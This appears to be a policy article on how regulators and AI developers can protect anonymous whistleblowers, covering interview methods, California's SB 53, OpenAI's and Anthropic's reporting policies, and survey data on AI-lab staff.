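| Were you at the meeting? | Which record would show what the meeting decided? | Dividing the six by attendance |
| How did you get the results? | Where does the company keep results like these? | Revealing what access she has |
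| Have you complained to a manager? | What record would show that managers knew? | Pointing to the two people who complained |
| Which run did you look at? | Which runs on this list should we examine? | Tying her to an entry in the access log |

The last question works best after the regulator has obtained the records for a wide area, such as every test for dangerous behaviour in the past year. The regulator can then send her a list of these records through the inbox. Any of the six could pick out the same run, so the regulator learns little from the choice about which of them is answering.

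If investigators interview only the six people on the project, they confirm where the report came from. Also interviewing 54 people from other projects would hide this better, but at 45 minutes each, the interviews would take 45 hours instead of four and a half. The interviewer should ask everyone the same questions in the same order, and schedule people alphabetically rather than starting with those who seem most likely to know something.

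Interviewers should not use the reporter's wording in these interviews. If her letter says that the company "buried" a test, an interviewer who repeats the word may remind the project lead of who used it at work. One way to prevent this is to give the letter to a case officer and have somebody who has never read it conduct the interviews. The interviewer might miss an evasive answer, but the case officer can read the notes and add a question to be put to every interviewee.

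The engineer would then have the same interview as her colleagues. She could say, under her own name, that the run looked valid to her, as any tester might. This puts her evidence on record without connecting her to the letter, but the investigators may think that a witness has independently confirmed the anonymous report when both accounts come from her. They should therefore use the letter to decide where to look, and base their findings on the records and interviews.

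### Why investigators may need to know more

The project lead could fairly object to this approach. He may want to know whether his accuser saw the events, has a grudge against him or hopes to gain something. Stubben and Welch suggest that employees who expect to lose their jobs might make frivolous complaints to get legal protection. An investigator who questions a stranger in writing can't see her hesitate, and a liar has days to prepare each answer.

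*Voluntary and Confidential Reporting*, guidance from the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), recommends accepting a confidential report at face value but verifying it where possible. It says people who want somebody punished should use a different system. Investigators need less certainty about the source to learn that a test is missing than to discipline the person who removed it.

First-hand knowledge may matter less than investigators assume. Stubben and Welch also compared reports from people who had witnessed a problem with reports from people who had heard about it. Managers were 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate the second-hand reports, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019). Witnesses may keep quiet because they were involved, and people rarely report a petty grievance on someone else's behalf.

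This result measures what managers concluded, which is not always what happened. Stubben, Burris and colleagues found in *Not just hearsay and rumor* that managers tend to consider second-hand reports more credible than first-hand ones and to act on them more often. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) attributes this partly to managers' belief that second-hand reporters want to help and have checked their information. Some of the difference may therefore reflect managers' trust rather than better reports. Still, an investigator has little reason to reject a report because the reporter didn't witness the event, or to make her reveal whether she did.

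If the regulator needs to check that the engineer has seen the results, it can ask a question that all six could answer, such as what other tests the file contains. A correct answer would make it unlikely that the report came from an outsider who was guessing, but it would not show which of the six she is.

Her motive is harder to test, because describing a quarrel with the project lead could identify her immediately. The investigator can instead assume that she hates him and ask whether the evidence would still prove the allegation. The results file and the two drafts would, but her word alone that he called the run faulty might not. His right to challenge the evidence also matters most for that claim.

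### When to ask for the name

An investigator should consider asking an anonymous reporter to become a confidential one if an important allegation depends on her word and no record or other witness can replace it. Asking may also be worthwhile if the danger is so urgent that the investigator needs to talk to her immediately, or if she has suffered retaliation and wants help that requires her name. Curiosity about her motives is not a good enough reason to ask.

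If possible, someone outside the company should ask the engineer for her name. That person should explain why the investigator needs it, who would learn it, how long they would keep it and who could force them to disclose it. The engineer should have time to consult a lawyer, who might be able to answer the investigator's questions for her. The investigator should also promise that, if she refuses, they will keep pursuing whatever the records can prove.

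Some reporters decide to give their names after speaking to a person they trust. In Safecall's *The state of speak‑up culture in 2026* (2026), Royal Mail describes callers who at first want anonymity and then feel safe enough to identify themselves. This is one client's experience, published by a vendor. A friendly conversation can also lead someone to reveal more than she intended, so the call handler should explain the consequences of giving a name before accepting one.

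If the engineer refuses, the regulator may have to drop the allegation about the project lead's remark, but it can still ask the company to explain the missing test.

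## What do AI developers promise anonymous reporters, and do the promises hold?

AI developers promise to accept anonymous reports and not to punish the people who send them. California's SB 53 requires this of the largest developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have also stated in published policies that they cannot look up an anonymous reporter's identity. If the engineer reported to her own company instead of a regulator, the project lead could still guess that she wrote the report, even if the company had no way to look up her identity.

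### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must run an internal channel for anonymous reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of the law's transparency rules. As LawAI explains, the developer must update the reporter every month and tell its board every quarter about the reports and its responses.

The quarterly reports make it harder for managers to ignore a warning. They also show the engineer's account to more people, and the law does not require the company to remove identifying details first. A report that accuses an officer or director must not go to that person, but the project lead is probably neither, so the company could show him what she wrote. The monthly updates may also come too late for her, since the company could release the model before the first one.

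The channel is for "covered employees", who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents and should include the engineer. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use it too, to report a violation of the law. Contractors have no such right, because legislators removed them from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Excluding contractors can also make employees easier to identify. If two of the six people on a project were contractors and only employees could use the channel, a report through it would leave four suspects.

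LawAI also found that SB 53 requires less of an employee to use the channel than to win a retaliation claim. She may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a serious danger or a breach, but to win a claim she needs reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere reporter whose reasons turn out to be weak could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

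The engineer could fall into this gap because the project lead told her the run was faulty. She would have to show that a reasonable tester could have disagreed with him, so she should write down her reasons before she reports and leave them with a lawyer. It would also help to report that the company had published a misleading safety report, rather than report a "catastrophic risk", because she could more easily show reasonable cause to believe it. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which she can hardly calculate from one test.

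According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), the law also forbids contracts and policies that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten or eleven minutes. A lawsuit is a bigger threat because the reporter can seek damages and a court order, and the burden of proof can shift to the employer.

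#### Which companies must comply?

A company counts as a large frontier developer if it has started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both conditions. National Law Review notes that affiliates' revenue counts, so a young developer can qualify if it belongs to a high-revenue group.

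Google, Meta and Anthropic easily pass the revenue test. The computing threshold is about a month's work for 100,000 AI chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. The leading US developers have probably all passed it by now, but California does not appear to publish a list of covered developers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

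### What the companies have published

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Their codes of conduct and a late 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute show some of what they promise, though the survey has no column for Meta.

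| Developer | What is public | Who can receive a report | Promise about anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Compliance, managers, HR, legal or security staff | It cannot get identifying metadata from its hotline |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling rules | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | It "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter" |
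| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | A board member, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Technical measures protect the reporter's identity |
| Meta | Code of conduct and a hotline | Channels listed in the code | The full whistleblower policy is not public |
| xAI | A short statement about reports to government | Legal, HR or a manager | Anonymous reports allowed, with no technical measures specified |

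Google DeepMind said in the survey that its policy was public and gave a link to Google's code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute disagreed, because the code describes reporting channels but is not the policy itself. Google DeepMind also claimed the strictest deadlines, including a final outcome within 90 days, and said reporters had a right to go to the board or a regulator if the company missed them. Outsiders cannot check these claims against the policy because it is unpublished.

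#### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's (2026) Raising Concerns Policy, issued on 12 January, the compliance team manages the anonymous hotline, called the Integrity Line, and oversees the review of reports. OpenAI promises anonymous reporters that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The company may ask for more information or a meeting, but only through the hotline, and the reporter can refuse.

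OpenAI's compliance team reviews safety concerns with "relevant subject matter experts". If the engineer reported the missing monitoring test, the most relevant experts would be the other people on her project, including the project lead. OpenAI promises to share information only with people who need to know it, but its policy does not exclude her project team from that group. According to the policy, a safety review checks that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. The review could therefore end with a finding that the project lead had the authority to leave the test out.

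Security staff may lead misconduct investigations, and the policy counts leaks to the media as misconduct that colleagues should report. Employees are free to contact regulators without telling the company, but an engineer who went to a newspaper could be reported to the same hotline.

The main text of OpenAI's policy neither forbids staff to search for an anonymous reporter nor warns that a report's content may identify its author. A reporter might argue that such a search is retaliation, since OpenAI's definition includes adverse action intended to discourage people from raising concerns. The appendix for the European Union makes a stronger, clearer promise to staff there by adopting the Whistleblower Directive's rule on protecting information that could indirectly reveal a reporter.

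OpenAI's policy is more generous than SB 53 in one respect. It defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, so the engineer could meet that test without showing that anybody might die. But AIWI warns that employees may be unable to enforce such promises in court, because American employment contracts usually let the company dismiss people at will.

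AIWI made 13 recommendations about OpenAI's earlier policy and found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of them. OpenAI said, though, that it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent the recommendations. The new policy still did not commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may provide both anyway.

#### Anthropic

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that NAVEX, a hotline company, provides Anthropic's anonymous reporting tool. An outside provider can keep login records away from the employer. But the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior figure who may already know who worked on a test and who had doubts about it.

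The policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's scaling rules. Other misconduct falls under separate policies, which were unpublished at the time. A reporter at Anthropic would therefore need to work out whether omitting a result from a safety report broke the scaling rules. If the company weakened those rules, the channel would also cover less. However, the policy seems to let outside research partners report, whom SB 53 does not cover.

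In its account of the policy, AIWI doesn't mention a ban on trying to identify a reporter or a warning about small teams. The Future of Life Institute didn't ask about either in its survey. It asked whether a company had technical measures such as an encrypted system, so a company could give the best available answer even if its managers were free to guess who had written each report.

### Two different promises

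A promise about the system, such as "We do not store your name," covers what the software records. An outside expert can test it by sending a trial report and inspecting what arrives. A promise about the outcome says that nobody will work out who the reporter is, and no company can guarantee that to a member of a six-person project, because it can't control what her colleagues remember.

Anthropic says it "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter." That may well be accurate as a description of the NAVEX tool, but a frightened employee could easily take it to mean that she can't be found, which would be wrong if only she and five others knew the fact. OpenAI's wording is more precise because it mentions metadata, but its promise covers only the hotline, not the messages and documents that OpenAI's leak-finding tool can reportedly search.

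Even groups that support whistleblowers find it hard to word these promises. On the page for its 2026 staff survey, AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to detect fake answers. It may mean two different kinds of metadata, but respondents can't tell.

### What an honest promise could look like

A company could show the engineer the following statement before she starts typing:

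> This form does not ask for your name, and we cannot get your name or network address from the company that runs it. But if only a few people know what you are about to tell us, one of them may guess that it came from you, and we cannot prevent that. We will not search logs, messages or writing samples to find out who you are, and we will discipline anyone who does. Neither the people whose conduct you describe nor anyone investigating a separate data breach will see your report. Before we ask your team a question that could point to you, we will post it here and give you three working days to reply, unless someone could be hurt in the meantime. If people find out who you are, we will not punish you, and we will not punish anyone they suspect by mistake. You may speak to your own lawyer or a regulator first.

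The company can keep all of these promises, but only if it binds the security team and the project lead as well as the hotline staff. The promise about access logs is probably the hardest to keep because security staff also review the logs for other reasons, so the people investigating a breach should not see her report.

Some people will read the warning and close the form, and the company may lose reports it needed. It could lose fewer by first asking roughly how many people know the fact, and showing the full warning only if the answer is below a threshold such as 20. The form should not save the answer, because that would also be a clue to the reporter's identity. The full warning would then not needlessly scare off someone reporting a problem that hundreds of colleagues had seen. It would still scare off the engineer, but she might then take her draft to a lawyer.

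### Do the promises hold in practice?

There is no public evidence that a major AI developer has identified anyone from a report to its anonymous hotline, but there is also little evidence that none has. In 2025, *Call on AI Companies* noted that none of the major developers published figures on how well their reporting systems worked. Anthropic has since committed to monitoring its system, and had earlier given METR, the independent evaluator, some informal information about the system's use. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were not anonymous reporters, so their dispute is not evidence of whether the hotline protects anonymity.

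Useful figures would include the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and the number of people who later complained of retaliation. A company would have to publish them carefully. If it announced that it received one anonymous safety report between July and September, the project lead would learn that there was a report to look for.

Companies have reacted very differently to requests for openness. Transformer reported that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies. AIWI declined to name the company.

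#### What staff know and believe

AIWI has surveyed staff at the leading developers, and its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in 2025 on The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Of those who responded, 55 percent did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. More than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

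Koch gave no sample size, and AIWI sent the survey partly through its own network, so the respondents may have been unusually worried about their employers. They also answered before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI expanded its own. Still, if hardly anyone has heard of the hotline, the engineer could attract attention by asking a colleague where to find it. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies* had not asked about the procedures because "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A company could solve this by sending everyone the link once a year.

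Another insider expected subtle consequences from using an official channel. Figures from the SEC's reward programme, which AIWI cites, suggest that such fears are reasonable. About 75 percent of successful reporters had first raised the problem with their employer, but people who had done so made up 95 percent of the documented retaliation cases. These figures come from different groups, so the true difference in risk is unknown. If they described the same group, people who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. Part of the difference arises because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it never hears about.

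#### Sixteen anonymous cases

Of the sixteen anonymous AI safety cases in AIWI's *Case Studies*, seven concerned OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. AIWI records no case in which an employer found the source, but that is weak evidence that sources are safe, because a company might identify one and quietly leave that person off the next project.

The sources went to journalists, so the cases are not evidence of how well hotlines protect people. AIWI believes that in each case internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem, but it relied on public information and did not contact the companies. In at least three cases, the sources also included government officials, who had less to fear from an AI developer than its own staff did.

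The stories often had multiple sources. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, one of whom had tested its o3 model, said the company had cut safety tests from months to days. Many employees can notice a shorter schedule, so the story did not narrow the possible sources to a handful of people, as the engineer's missing test does. Even the way a story describes a source can narrow the search, since far fewer people test a model than are "familiar with" its testing.

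A few disclosures came from a single person. For example, a Meta employee revealed a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed it was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. The document had passed through Meta's legal and engineering teams and its chief ethicist, so the source probably had a much larger group to hide in than the engineer has.

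#### Why so few famous whistleblowers were anonymous

Only 13 percent of the 30 well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had sought anonymity. The figure is low partly because the sample relied on lists of famous cases. Beri and Baker also suggest that distress may have kept some people from thinking carefully about how to protect themselves. Others may have gone public for protection, because an employer may hesitate to punish someone the press is watching.

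The bias towards famous cases could account for the whole result. Suppose half of all reporters seek anonymity, but those who give their names are seven times as likely to become famous. Then only one in eight famous reporters would have sought anonymity, which is almost exactly what Beri and Baker found. By comparison, NAVEX's median customer receives more than half of its reports anonymously.

Beri and Baker's data are more useful for showing where people go when their first report fails. Half of the 30 people reported first inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent made their final report to somebody outside it. An engineer who tries her company's hotline first may therefore need to report again, and the company will then have her first report to compare with the second.
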